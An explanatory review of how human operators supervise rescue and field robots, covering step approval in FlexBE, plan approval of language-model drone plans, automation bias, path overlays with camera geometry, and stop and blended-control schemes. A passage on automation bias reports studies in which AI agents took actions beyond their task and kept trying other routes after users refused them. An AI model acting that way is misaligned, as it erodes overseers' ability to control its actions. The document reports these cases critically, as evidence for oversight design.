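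A correct rule can also be applied to wrong information. The condition "measured" may be true because the sensor returned a number, even if the signal bounced off a hanging sheet. For this reason, *EvoPlan* (2026), a study with a small wheeled robot called Jackal, applies its rules to measurements from the robot's actual movement as well as to the plan.

### Approving only the risky steps

An operator can catch mistakes that the software lacks the knowledge to detect, but having the operator approve every step would make the robot very slow. Teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, held from 2012 to 2015, had to find a compromise. In the final in June 2015, humanoid robots had an hour to complete eight tasks in a mock disaster, including opening a door, turning a valve and crossing rubble. The organisers weakened the radio link so that operators couldn't guide every movement by hand. *Flexible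 Behavior Trees* (2022) explains that operators also needed a way to interrupt and rearrange the robot's behaviour as conditions changed.

Philipp Schillinger at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed a solution for one of the teams, Team ViGIR. His Flexible Behavior Engine, or FlexBE, represents a task as a network of states. Each state is one action, such as planning a route to the door, and its result determines the next state. The developers assign a threshold a to each transition between states, and the operator sets an autonomy level A for the robot. The levels are Off, Low, High and Full. The software makes a transition by itself only if

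a < A.

The robot makes a transition without confirmation only if the transition's threshold is strictly lower than the current autonomy level. Otherwise, the system highlights the transition on the operator's screen and waits for confirmation. For example, a team could give "drive up to the wall" the threshold Low and "enter the opening" the threshold High. With the autonomy level at High, the robot would drive to the wall by itself and then wait. At Low, it would wait before both steps. A transition with the threshold Full requires confirmation at every autonomy level.

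The operator can change the level during the task or choose a different transition from the one the software suggests. Team ViGIR divided this work among four people. One supervised the transitions, and another had to confirm that each footstep plan looked safe. On the first day, the connection was too weak for the operators to display footstep plans of more than ten steps. They couldn't check longer plans, so they created the plans to reach the valve by hand.

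On the second day, after the robot had moved its hand to a door handle, FlexBE stopped and displayed a request for permission to continue. An operator saw on the camera image that the hand was in the wrong place and corrected it. Romay and colleagues write that the robot would otherwise have missed the handle. The error appeared only once the arm had moved, so no earlier check could have caught it. The operator could check again at that point because the task was broken into steps.

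In laboratory tests, the robot finished tasks faster with FlexBE, even though it had to wait for human confirmation, than when an operator commanded each step. Opening a door took 2 minutes 12 seconds with FlexBE and human help, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds with the operator alone. Turning a valve took 2 minutes 19 seconds with FlexBE and 4 minutes 53 seconds with the operator alone. Romay and colleagues describe these improvements as "twice as fast" and "150% faster", but their times work out at about 1.8 and 2.1 times as fast. They give only one time per method and task, and the robot couldn't walk in these tests because a leg sensor was damaged.

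FlexBE has been influential more for its design than for any measured improvement. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites it as an important precedent but does not use it as a numerical baseline, because the original FlexBE article had no comparable figures for speed or reliability. FlexBE is still available for both ROS 1 and ROS 2. Its documentation describes it as a supervisor for other controllers and says that fast, safety-critical control is not its focus.

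The method's weakness is that developers choose the thresholds before the mission. If they consider "drive forward 2 m" harmless, the robot won't stop for confirmation even when there is a hole two metres ahead. Software assistants that edit files or run programs now use a similar method. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version that blocks some actions, allows others and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much damage they could do and whether it could be undone. This version also depends on sorting actions correctly, and on rubble the same movement can belong in a different category a metre further on.

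### Approving a whole plan

FlexBE's developers wrote its behaviours by hand, but an operator working with a language model may have to approve a plan that nobody has seen before. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, tested this kind of approval with three simulated drones. Their system, LLM-CRF, accepts spoken requests and marks made on images, which a language model (Qwen-14B-Chat) turns into a plan for all three drones. The operator sees a short summary and can also open the model's reasoning and read the code that the drones will run. The plan doesn't run until the operator confirms it. If the operator rejects it and gives a reason, the model has to treat the reason as a new constraint and plan again.

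One drone mapped the obstacles from above, one flew low with an infrared camera to find survivors, and one relayed radio signals. A mission failed if any drone hit an obstacle, lost the radio link, flew low over unmapped ground or entered a zone of strong wind. Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, attempted ten disaster scenes with each of four methods, for 100 trials per method. They then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

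| Method | Missions that succeeded | Survivors found | Average mission time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators write the code by hand | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Unaided language model | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| LLM-CRF without human feedback | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| LLM-CRF with human feedback | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The difference between 62% and 94% is far too large to be chance, and it is the best figure available for what human feedback can add to a language model's plan. (The biggest improvement in the table, from 11% to 62%, didn't involve human feedback. It came from giving the model a collection of facts and tactics and some worked examples.)

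It is much less clear that approval before launch produced the gain. Of the 38 failures without feedback, 19 happened because a drone flew into a wind zone. These zones appeared at random places more than a minute after the start, so an operator reviewing the plan before launch couldn't have known about them. If approval had prevented all the other failures and none of these, the success rate would have risen to 81%. Something else must therefore explain at least 13 of the 32 percentage points gained.

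Ji and colleagues' example of feedback is an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest quadrant. This is an intervention during the mission, but the article combines it with approval of the initial plan. The operators may also have learned something about the scenes, since each person flew every scene with all four methods and the article doesn't give the order.

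The comparison with the manual method, in which operators wrote, debugged and ran Python code, is not very informative either. LLM-CRF was 64% faster, which mainly shows that reading a program is quicker than writing one. Most drone operators would plan a search by drawing an area or placing waypoints on a map, which the study didn't test. The difference between 87% and 94% of missions is also small enough that it could be chance with ten participants.

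The workload scores are not a sound basis for judging whether approval is tiring, because the table and the text contradict each other. In the table, workload is lower with feedback (28.3) than without it (42.8). In the text, Ji and colleagues write that feedback increased the score from 28.3 to 42.8 and call this a minimal burden. Either result is possible. Reviewing plans is extra work, but it may spare people the frustration of watching a drone crash because nobody could correct its plan, and the questionnaire counts frustration too. The reported 42.9% reduction compared with manual coding is also wrong, because 42.9 is the difference in points. If the table is right, the reduction is about 60%. If the text is right, it is 28.4 points, or about 40%.

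Ji and colleagues also claim that confirmation completely removes the risk of errors from the language model during execution. Six of the 100 missions with confirmation failed, and the article doesn't explain why. Confirmation ensures that the drones run the code the operator approved, including any mistakes the operator overlooked. The article reports that the system successfully replanned in 97% of the cases operators flagged, but not how many bad plans they failed to flag. It also doesn't report how often anyone opened the reasoning or read the code, so readers can't tell which of the three views helped.

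### Asking only when the software disagrees

In *HMCF*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that calls on the person less often. A central language model assigns tasks to a team of robots, and each robot has its own language model that checks whether it can do its task. In simulated tests, the software asked a human supervisor for help only when these models disagreed, and the supervisor could answer only yes or no.

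The tests used 50 tasks in places such as a house, a shop and a garden, with ten runs of each. The full system succeeded in 92.4% of runs. Without the supervisor it succeeded in 88.2%, and without either the supervisor or the robots' automatic checks it succeeded in 76.6%. The automatic checks therefore added nearly 12 percentage points and the supervisor about 4. The supervisor also reduced the average task from 17 steps to 15.

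The article claims an improvement of 4.76% over the best existing methods. That is exactly the relative difference between 92.4% and 88.2%, so it seems to measure the supervisor's contribution. Without a supervisor, the system performed about as well as the best rival method, which succeeded in 88% of runs.

The supervisor in these tests was an expert on the simulator and always gave the right answer. Real operators will sometimes be wrong, so the 4 points are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for this kind of question. Also, if all the models agree on a bad plan, nobody asks the supervisor. Such agreement is more likely because the robots' checks all used GPT-4o and could share its mistakes.

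The researchers also had two rovers and a robot dog search a laboratory for apples. The robots found all the apples but could not reach them, so they asked a person for help. This shows that the system can run on real machines, but one demonstration is little evidence of how often human answers would help in a disaster.

### The time that approval takes

In the LLM-CRF study, missions with human feedback took 76 seconds longer on average than those without it. The real delay was probably smaller, because the clock stopped when a mission failed, and missions without feedback failed much more often. A delay of about a minute is worthwhile for checking one plan that covers a whole search, but far too long for checking each command from a robot that produces five a second, like the small LLaVA robot in the lecture hall.

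The problem gets worse when one operator supervises several robots. If ten robots each need one decision a minute, the operator has six seconds per decision, including the time to work out which robot needs it. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) studies requests from a single robot and leaves to future work the case where several robots compete for an operator's attention. For now, a team that wants careful approval either needs more operators or has to let its robots wait.

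### Approving out of habit

An operator who has just approved twenty good plans may approve the next one without reading it. Psychologists call this kind of over-reliance on a machine automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two forms of it: people follow wrong advice, and they miss problems that the machine hasn't flagged. Automatic checks could encourage the second form in rescue work. A plan marked "no collisions found" looks safe, even if the map shows a loose slab as solid ground.

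Research on automation bias suggests that rescue operators are at risk of it, but doesn't show how much. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Time pressure is a less certain cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice for pathologists, notes that earlier experiments disagree on its effect, which may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the bias seems to vary with the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

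The most direct evidence on approval comes from people who use AI assistants on their computers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested assistants that sometimes took actions beyond their task. Under one design, users wrote rules in advance, including rules about when the assistant had to ask them. The assistants carried out 148 excessive actions under this design, and users had personally approved 133 of them. The users saw fewer requests about such actions than people with the other designs, but they approved a larger share. This is a warning for systems like FlexBE, because asking fewer questions doesn't guarantee that people will consider each one more carefully. (The requests covered only actions that the users had earlier chosen to decide case by case, so the designs weren't asking quite the same questions.)

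The wording of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with software assistants and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A robot operator asked to approve "forward 5 m at 0.4 m/s" has the same problem, because the text doesn't show whether the robot would hit a wall.

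Frequent approval is also a poor reason to give a robot more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than from trust. One participant also found that refusing several requests didn't stop the assistant from trying other approaches, and could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. Similarly, after an operator rejects a route, a robot's planner could produce a slightly different one through the same dangerous opening, so the operator has to check the new plan as carefully as the old one.

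These users were at desks, and an operator searching for survivors probably pays more attention. But neither LLM-CRF nor HMCF was a good test of whether that attention lasts. HMCF's supervisor was always right by design. In the LLM-CRF study, nearly four in ten plans failed without feedback, so operators had good reason to read them, and each person flew only ten missions with the full system. A better planner might produce one bad plan in a hundred, and an operator used to confirming good plans might approve the bad one without checking it.

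The EU's AI Act requires providers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, but awareness doesn't give an operator more time to read instructions. Changing the task may help more. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase over-reliance. A rescue interface could ask the operator to mark the safest opening on the camera image before it displays the robot's choice. This would take too long for every movement, but it might be worthwhile before the robot enters a gap it may not be able to back out of.

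## Showing the planned path on the map and the camera image

An overlay is a drawing of the planned path on a map or camera image. Unlike a text instruction, it shows the route and its surroundings together. This helps only if the software draws the route in the right place and the picture includes the obstacles that matter.

### From map coordinates to pixels

A path planner stores its route as a list of points on the map. Drawing them on a map view is easy because the software only has to scale them to the screen. To draw them on the camera image, it first has to work out where each point lies relative to the robot. If the robot is at (x, y) with heading θ, a path point at (Xₘ, Yₘ) lies

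forward = (Xₘ − x) cos θ + (Yₘ − y) sin θ

left = (Yₘ − y) cos θ − (Xₘ − x) sin θ

The software then uses the pinhole camera model, which treats the lens as a single point that light passes through in straight lines. A point X to the right of the camera, Y below it and Z in front of it appears in the image at

u = cᵤ + f · X/Z

v = cᵥ + f · Y/Z

The pixel coordinates u and v are measured from the left and top edges of the image, (cᵤ, cᵥ) is the image centre, and f is the focal length in pixels. For a level camera directly above the robot's centre, at height h over flat ground, X is minus the "left" value, Y is h, and Z is the "forward" value. Real software also has to account for the camera's position on the robot, its tilt and lens distortion.

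Suppose the robot in the wall example has a camera 0.5 m above the floor that takes 640 × 480 pixel images, with f = 600. At the near side of the opening, 4 m ahead, a strip as wide as the robot (0.5 m) is 75 pixels wide and the 0.9 m opening is 135 pixels wide. The operator therefore sees 30 pixels of spare floor on each side.

Distances along the path are much harder to judge. The half metre between the front and back of the wall takes up only about 8 rows of pixels. This camera can't see the floor closer than 1.25 m, so the first part of the path isn't in the picture.

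### Three degrees of tilt

From a height of 0.5 m, a point on the floor 4 m away lies 7.1° below horizontal. Suppose the software draws a mark there, but the camera points 3° further down than the software has recorded. The mark then covers a patch of floor that is really 10.1° below horizontal and only 2.8 m away. If the camera points 3° further up instead, the mark covers floor 4.1° below horizontal, 6.9 m away. The general formula is

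d′ = h / tan(α ± 3°), with α = arctan(h/d),

where d is the point's true distance and d′ is the distance at which the mark appears.

| True distance | Where the mark appears if the camera points 3° too low | Where it appears if the camera points 3° too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.6 m | 2.6 m |
| 4 m | 2.8 m | 6.9 m |
| 8 m | 4.3 m | about 50 m |

If a path ends 4 m away and there is a hole at 3.5 m, a camera that points too low makes the path seem to stop 0.7 m before the hole. An operator could then approve the path without realizing that it reaches the hole. Some errors are easier to notice against upright surfaces. If the camera points too high and there is a solid wall at 4 m, the mark for the end of the path would appear 21 cm up the wall, which looks wrong. The error is harder to notice in open rubble, which has fewer clean edges.

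A robot with tracks 0.6 m long tips by 3° when its front end climbs onto a piece of debris 3 cm high. Motion sensors can measure this tilt, and the software can correct the drawing, but only if it matches each image with a tilt reading from the same moment. If the robot is rocking at 30° per second, a reading taken a tenth of a second too late is off by 3°. Uneven ground causes errors even when the tilt reading is perfect. If the floor ahead is a slab 20 cm higher than the software assumes, the mark for the 4 m point appears 2.4 m away.

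A higher camera reduces the problem. At 1.5 m, the same 3° error moves the mark to 3.4 m or 4.7 m. But a robot built to enter small voids can't carry a tall mast, so half a metre is a realistic camera height. Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues, in *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, describe a rescue robot, with cameras 50 cm above the ground, that firefighters drove through a mock tunnel accident in 2011.

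### What each view depends on

A map view shows the route from above, while a camera overlay shows it from the robot's position. A mixed-reality preview shows a virtual robot carrying out the movement in a three-dimensional scene, on a screen or in a headset.

| View | Data the software needs | What the operator can compare the path with |
|---|---|---|
| Map view | path, map, and the pose to mark the robot's position | obstacles on the map |
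| Camera overlay | path, pose including tilt, camera calibration, height of the ground | the real scene, as far as the camera can see it |
| Mixed-reality preview | planned movement, 3D model of the site, model of the robot's body | the space around the whole robot, including its arms and legs |

A map view shows the operator the same obstacles the planner used, so if a cable across an opening is missing from the map, the planner can't avoid it and the operator can't see it. A camera image can show the cable because it doesn't depend on the map. This is probably the best reason to draw the path on the camera image, although a wrong pose estimate can put the path in the wrong place and mislead the operator too.

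A camera overlay still needs a map beside it. In *Enhanced Teleoperation Interfaces for Multi-Second Latency Conditions*, Luz, Silva and Ventura (2023) built an interface in which the operator steers a semi-transparent avatar of the robot and the real robot follows it. The avatar vanished from the image whenever it left the camera's field of view, so the researchers added a map centred on the robot to let the operator keep steering.

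### Hector UI

In *Hector UI*, Fabian and von Stryk (2025) describe an operator interface for rescue robots that they first presented at a conference in 2023. It runs on top of RViz, the standard 3D viewer for ROS. The 3D view shows the robot, including the position of its flippers and arm, and its sensor data. Two camera images, the robot's status and a control panel surround this view.

Under supervisory control, the operator sees the planned path and a list of tasks with the current one highlighted. Buttons let the operator pause or stop the mission, skip a task or go back to the previous one. To change the robot's behaviour in a way the current program doesn't support, the operator has to halt the mission first. The screen also has an emergency stop, but it isn't reliable enough for critical situations.

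The corner of each camera image shows the frame rate and the latency (the delay before the picture reaches the operator). Operators can use the latency to judge when not to trust a narrow gap on the screen. With a latency of half a second, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s is 20 cm further on than the image shows, which is the entire clearance in the wall example.

The whole interface changes colour with the control mode: blue for autonomous driving, orange for direct driving, vermilion for using the arm and bluish green for the safe mode. Arm control has its own colour because operators had several times thought the gamepad was controlling the arm when it was still driving the robot, and had bumped into things.

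The team's experience also shows that the best view depends on the ground. In a mostly flat nuclear plant, the 3D view was better than the cameras for judging whether the robot would fit through a doorway. On the rough test courses of the RoboCup rescue league, the pose was often unstable, and operators couldn't easily tell whether the robot on the screen matched the real one. They had little trust in the 3D view when they had to drive quickly. Rubble, where rescuers most want the 3D view, is much more like the RoboCup course, so the view may be least reliable there.

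The team won an inspection contest in France in 2017 with a predecessor of Hector UI, and a German rescue robotics task force used Hector UI along with another interface after a fire at a residential complex in Essen in 2022. Fabian and von Stryk didn't compare operators with and without the path display, so these successes don't show how much the display helped.

The tunnel trial shows that a plan display does little to help an operator when the planner can't produce a usable plan. Larochelle and colleagues showed the robot's plan in its own part of the screen, next to the video and the map. They considered it crucial that the plan was always available, easy to understand, editable by the operator and synchronised with the robot's actions. But the path planner had difficulty with the cluttered scene, and the three firefighters had to drive the robot by hand.

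### Choosing a route and previewing a movement

An operator who sees only one route can accept or reject it, but may not know the alternatives. *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes CENTAURO, a system that can display two routes. Its robot has four legs that end in wheels, so it can drive on flat ground and step over obstacles.

The planner works from a height map, a grid that stores the height of the ground in each cell. In one test, the robot had to reach a platform at the top of some steps, with a patch of gravel in the way. The gravel was nearly flat, so it barely showed up on the height map. A second program, which classified the terrain using camera images and laser measurements of slope and roughness, identified the gravel clearly.

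The software combined both sources into a penalty for each part of the ground and looked for the route with the lowest total penalty. The route went straight over the gravel when the terrain type had a low weight, and around it when the weight was higher. The interface drew the direct route in red and the longer one in blue, and the operator could choose between them. This is a good use of the operator's judgement because people at the site may know whether the gravel is firm. However, the blue route would look like a pointless detour on a plain height map, so the operator also needs to see the terrain map.

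CENTAURO also had a 3D model of the robot and its surroundings, which the software updated during the mission. For a difficult step, the operators could freeze the real robot and move the virtual one with the same controls. In the model, they tried several ways of crossing a 50 cm gap before choosing one for the real robot.

In the same evaluation's autonomous test, the robot drove around the debris and started up the steps, then lost its balance. The planner's model of the robot was out of date and left out recent changes such as the battery, so its calculated centre of mass was wrong. A preview based on that model could have shown the path accurately, but it would presumably also have shown the robot climbing safely.

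*ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that offers this kind of preview for robot arms. The operator wears a headset, sets a start and a goal, and requests a plan. A virtual arm then performs the planned movement while the operator walks around it and checks the clearance from different sides. The operator can also put a virtual block where the arm mustn't go and request a new plan. The real arm doesn't move until the operator presses a separate button.

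Previewing the planned path would be most useful before a rescue robot reaches through a gap or climbs over something. ERUPT isn't ready for that, since it handles only obstacles that stay still, and its developers haven't yet run a user study. It is also slow to load detailed shapes. Adding a cube to the planner's scene took 38 milliseconds on average, but a mesh of 20,000 triangles took 1.7 seconds. Rubble is irregular, so a preview would have to simplify its shape heavily and could easily leave out a thin piece of steel.

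### What a clean drawing can hide

A grid map also simplifies the ground, because it usually stores one label per cell even if the cell contains several kinds of ground. If 60% of a cell is clear road and 40% is rubble, a program that keeps the most common label will label the whole cell "clear road", and a path drawn through the cell will look safe even if it crosses the rubble.

In *Semantic Map Sharing and Capability-Aware Coverage Planning for AI-Native 6G Robotic Coordination*, Dhafer, Wang and Hao (2026) tested a system like this in a simulated disaster site. A program labelled the ground in aerial images, and a planner divided the map cells among drones and four-legged robots according to where each could go. In ten trials, robots ran into conflicts in fewer than 10% of their assigned cells, mainly because cells labelled passable contained impassable ground. The robots corrected the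 map on arrival and planned a new route.

That is tolerable if the robot detects the problem in time. It is less comforting for an operator who approved the route beforehand, because the map gave no sign that these cells were different from the others. With 50 independent cells on a route and a 5% chance of a conflict in each, the chance of at least one would be 92%. (The trials didn't report rates for individual routes, and bad cells tend to be next to each other, so this only illustrates how quickly small rates add up.)

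Smaller cells reduce the problem but don't remove it. Dhafer and colleagues measured how much impassable ground was hidden under passable labels in 80 scenes. The share was 7.0% on a grid of 8 × 8 cells, 3.1% on the 20 × 20 grid used in the simulations, and 1.5% on a 40 × 40 grid. Finer grids also require more planning. The longest route for a single robot grew from about 59 steps on the coarsest grid to 1,380 on the finest.

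These figures depend on the labels in the original image being right. The labelling program did worse on several of the types that matter most in a disaster, including damaged buildings and blocked roads. "Passable" can also include unexpected surfaces, such as the debris-blocked roads that a separate comparison of planners permitted for the ground robot. An interface could help by marking mixed cells, or by letting the operator click on a cell to see the aerial image behind it.

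### Whether overlays make people faster or better

The best evidence that a drawn path helps comes from *Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people with no experience of remote driving steered a simulated wheeled robot over rough, moon-like ground, with a delay of 2.56 seconds between a command and its visible effect. Everyone drove with the plain delayed video and with three added displays. One drew the path the robot would follow if it carried out the commands perfectly. Another added a shaded area showing how far the robot could stray because of slip and other disturbances. The third showed a timeline of commands on their way to the robot.

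| Display | Task time | Mental load | Long pauses to wait for the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | shorter | lower | fewer |
| Path with envelope | no significant improvement | lower | no significant reduction |
| Command timeline | no measurable effect | no measurable effect | no measurable effect |

The timeline result suggests that drivers need to see where the robot will go, and that knowing when a command will arrive doesn't help much. On rubble, an accurate display should include the uncertainty, but the envelope didn't speed drivers up as the plain path did. It showed the worst case, which may have made them cautious. The envelope would also be hard to draw correctly on a real robot because that requires knowing how much the tracks can slip.

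Cardinaels and colleagues didn't measure driving accuracy separately and counted the fastest drive as the best. Cliffs and boundaries kept their robot from going far off the route, but a real robot can drive off the edge.

Luz and colleagues found less benefit in a similar experiment. Thirty people drove a simulated four-wheeled robot with a 3-second delay, and the wheels often lost traction. One interface drew the predicted path and final position on the video and the map. To calculate them, the software took the robot's last known pose and added up the commands that the robot hadn't yet carried out:

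θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ωₖ Δt

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + vₖ Δt cos θₖ₊₁

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + vₖ Δt sin θₖ₊₁

Here v is the forward speed, ω the turning rate and Δt the time each command lasts. The calculation doesn't include wheel slip. After 3 seconds at 0.4 m/s, the drawn path ends 1.2 m ahead, but a robot that loses half its travel to slip is only 0.6 m ahead.

People using this display reported less effort than with the plain video, but they drove significantly longer paths, probably because they overshot their targets and had to come back. The avatar interface did better overall, with a lower workload and improved robot safety, but it is hard to credit the drawing for this because the robot was avoiding obstacles by itself. Both displays confused people when the wheels lost traction.

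The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Both path displays assumed perfect grip, but traction losses were frequent in the experiment by Luz and colleagues. Cardinaels and colleagues tuned their disturbances to normal rough ground and blocked large detours. A drawn path seems to help as long as the robot roughly follows it, which is least likely on rubble.

Both studies also drew the results of the driver's own commands. Checking a path that software has chosen is a different task, and a faster driver isn't necessarily better at noticing a bad plan. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017) used a more suitable test, in which 32 novices looked at 14 planned arm movements and decided whether each would hit blocks on a table, using a headset, a flat screen or no drawing. Researchers can use this test to count the collisions people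 miss and the safe movements they reject. Repeating it with routes over rubble would be more useful to rescue teams than measuring driving time again.

Smaller studies give mixed results. In *fARfetch* (2026), 13 people directed a nearby robot either through augmented reality, which drew the path over their view of the real surroundings, or through a flat map in RViz. Augmented reality reduced their perceived workload. Both interfaces displayed a path, so this is evidence about where to draw it. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) had 17 people test a display of a robot arm's normally hidden target position. With the display, they lifted objects 24% faster but slid them no faster, and their workload didn't change significantly.

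In *Embodied Supervision* (2024), people had to work out which target a controlled system was heading for, and in one condition a moving joystick displayed the system's commands. Some ignored the joystick and others found it distracting. On average, participants chose faster with the joystick but performed worse, though larger control errors in those trials may explain part of the drop. Even so, quick approval isn't good evidence that an operator has understood the planned path on the display.

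### Drawings that cover the scene

Fabian and von Stryk cite design guidelines, co-written by Robin Murphy, that tell designers to "avoid overlays" and pop-up boxes except in absolutely critical events. Anything on top of the picture can hide a victim or a hole. But Fabian and von Stryk also conclude that, when time is short, depth information within the camera image would help more than a separate 3D view, because the operator may not be able to watch several places at once.

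The guideline makes most sense for windows and dialog boxes, which can cover a large area without warning, but some styles of drawn path can cover a lot too. In the wall example, a filled strip as wide as the robot would take up 240 of the 640 pixels along the bottom of the image, over the ground the robot is about to cross. Two thin lines along the strip's edges would show the same width and hide almost nothing.

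More detailed drawings cause more clutter. *ReachVox* (2025) tested showing a planned arm movement as a row of semi-transparent copies of the arm. In a pilot with six people, the copies helped participants understand how much space the arm would need, but also made the scene harder to see and increased mental effort. The researchers left this display out of their main study. Luz and colleagues made their avatar partly transparent so that operators could still see obstacles behind it.

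For a rescue robot, thin outlines on the camera image and a map beside it seem a sensible default, with the full preview shown only for a climb or a tight gap. The operator should also have a button to hide the overlay, because the ground beneath it is the part most worth checking.

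## Stopping the robot and taking over control

An operator who sees on the overlay that the planned path leads into a hole must be able to stop the robot or take control. Rescue robots can offer several overrides, from a pause that leaves the plan intact to a switch that cuts power to the motors. The milder overrides are more convenient because the robot can resume with little help, but they require most of its software to be working.

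| Override | What the operator sends | What it outranks | How autonomy resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | one message to the mission program | the mission's next movements | the operator presses "resume" |
| New waypoint | a point on the map | the destination the software chose | by itself, once the robot arrives |
| Spoken correction | a sentence, which a language model turns into actions | the remaining steps of the plan | the robot finishes the correction, then returns to the old plan if the model kept it |
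| Blended control | a stream of joystick commands | part of each machine command | the operator's share of the command shrinks again |
| Manual control | a stream of joystick commands | all the planner's commands | the operator hands control back, or a timer does |
| Emergency stop | a signal to the motors' power supply or brakes | everything | someone resets the stop, then gives a separate start command |

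### Pauses, waypoints and spoken corrections

In Hector UI, Fabian and von Stryk's interface, stopping a mission resets it, so an operator who only wants to look around briefly should press "pause".

When told to pause, some systems finish the current movement before stopping, as the HITCH humanoid does with every command. The motors also stay on during a pause, so another program can still move the robot. If the rubble may have shifted in the meantime, the software should update its map and plan a new path before the robot continues.

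After receiving a new waypoint, the robot still avoids every obstacle on its map, so the operator can't use a waypoint to send it through a gap that the map wrongly shows as blocked. Once the robot arrives, exploration software like SAFARI's would choose the next destination by its usual scoring. It could choose the place the operator had just steered the robot away from, so a lasting correction also needs a no-go area on the map.

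Speech would let the operator explain what is wrong. *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can interpret such corrections, using typed sentences and a virtual household robot. Four of the researchers gave the robot 484 instructions, 77 of them after it had carried out, or failed at, part of a plan. With five similar examples in the prompt, GPT-5 mini turned 67% of all the instructions into exactly the right actions, and the openly available Qwen3 managed 59%. Both models had more trouble with instructions that interrupted a plan.

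Interruptions are harder because the model has to keep track of which steps the robot has already completed and decide what happens to the rest of the plan. In one failure, the robot had picked up an egg and was about to put it on the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". GPT-4.1, which the researchers used while collecting the data, produced a plan that began by picking up the egg again. The model also has to handle interruptions that only pause the original task. If the user notices a dirty cup while the robot is making coffee, the robot should wash the cup and then go back to making coffee. For these cases, the researchers' labels tell the robot to restart the old plan at the first step that failed or that it hadn't yet tried.

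The marking was strict, so some of the "wrong" plans may have been harmless. But the simulator made the user's task easier by pausing after every action to allow an interruption, so nobody had to stop the robot halfway through a movement.

A language model is too slow to handle a stop command. Even with the faster of Pollini and colleagues' GPT models, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s would travel about half a metre while the model processed a short command. A simple keyword detector should handle the word "stop", and the operator should also have a stop button because a disaster site can be very noisy.

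### Blending human and machine commands

With blended control, the operator and the software steer at the same time. The usual rule is a weighted average:

command = (1 − α) × machine + α × human

The blending factor α runs from 0 (the software has full control) to 1 (the operator has full control). Suppose the planner commands 0.4 m/s straight ahead, and the operator commands 0.2 m/s with a left turn of 0.5 radians per second. With α = 0.5, the robot moves at 0.3 m/s and turns left at 0.25 radians per second. It follows a circle with a radius of 1.2 m instead of the 0.4 m the operator commanded.

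Averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. If the software steers left around a pillar while the operator steers right by the same amount, the turns cancel out and the robot drives into the pillar. A system that blends commands therefore needs to check the combined command separately for collisions.

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, used a different rule on a small research vessel in a harbour. When an alarm reports something unusual, such as a fire or a diver's flag, a model that accepts images and text picks a short, cautious manoeuvre. An operator on shore can override it with a joystick at any time, as the draft international code for autonomous ships requires. The rule is

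command = (1 − α) × machine + (0.5 + 0.5α) × human

Christensen and colleagues write that this guarantees the human at least 50% of the authority. The human's weight never falls below 0.5, but the two weights add up to more than 1 unless α is 1.

| α | Machine's weight | Human's weight | Human's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

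If the machine orders full thrust ahead and the operator orders full thrust astern, the result at α = 0 is half thrust ahead. The commands cancel out at α = 1/3, and the thrust turns astern only above that value. How soon it does so depends on how fast α rises after the operator touches the joystick. The rule's practical advantage over the ordinary average is that the vessel follows the machine's command at full strength while the joystick is centred, yet any push on the stick has some effect immediately.

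Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır (2018), in *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency*, tested the ordinary average on wheeled robots with delayed commands and faulty odometry. Their software recalculated α as the robot drove:

α = max(0, 1 − d/d₀) · max(0, 1 − (Δ/Δ₀)²)

Here d is the distance to the goal, and Δ is the difference between the operator's command and the software's. The limits d₀ and Δ₀ are the values at which the operator loses all influence, and d₀ was 15 m. Under this formula, an operator who agrees with the software has 20% of the control at 12 m from the goal and 80% at 3 m. But the article's discussion describes the opposite, with the software taking over near the goal and frustrating operators who wanted to correct their heading there. One of the two must be wrong, so it isn't clear which rule the participants used.

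The part with Δ is poorly suited to an override because it gives the operator's command less weight the more that command differs from the software's. An operator who has spotted a hole that the software failed to detect will give a very different command, which will therefore have less effect.

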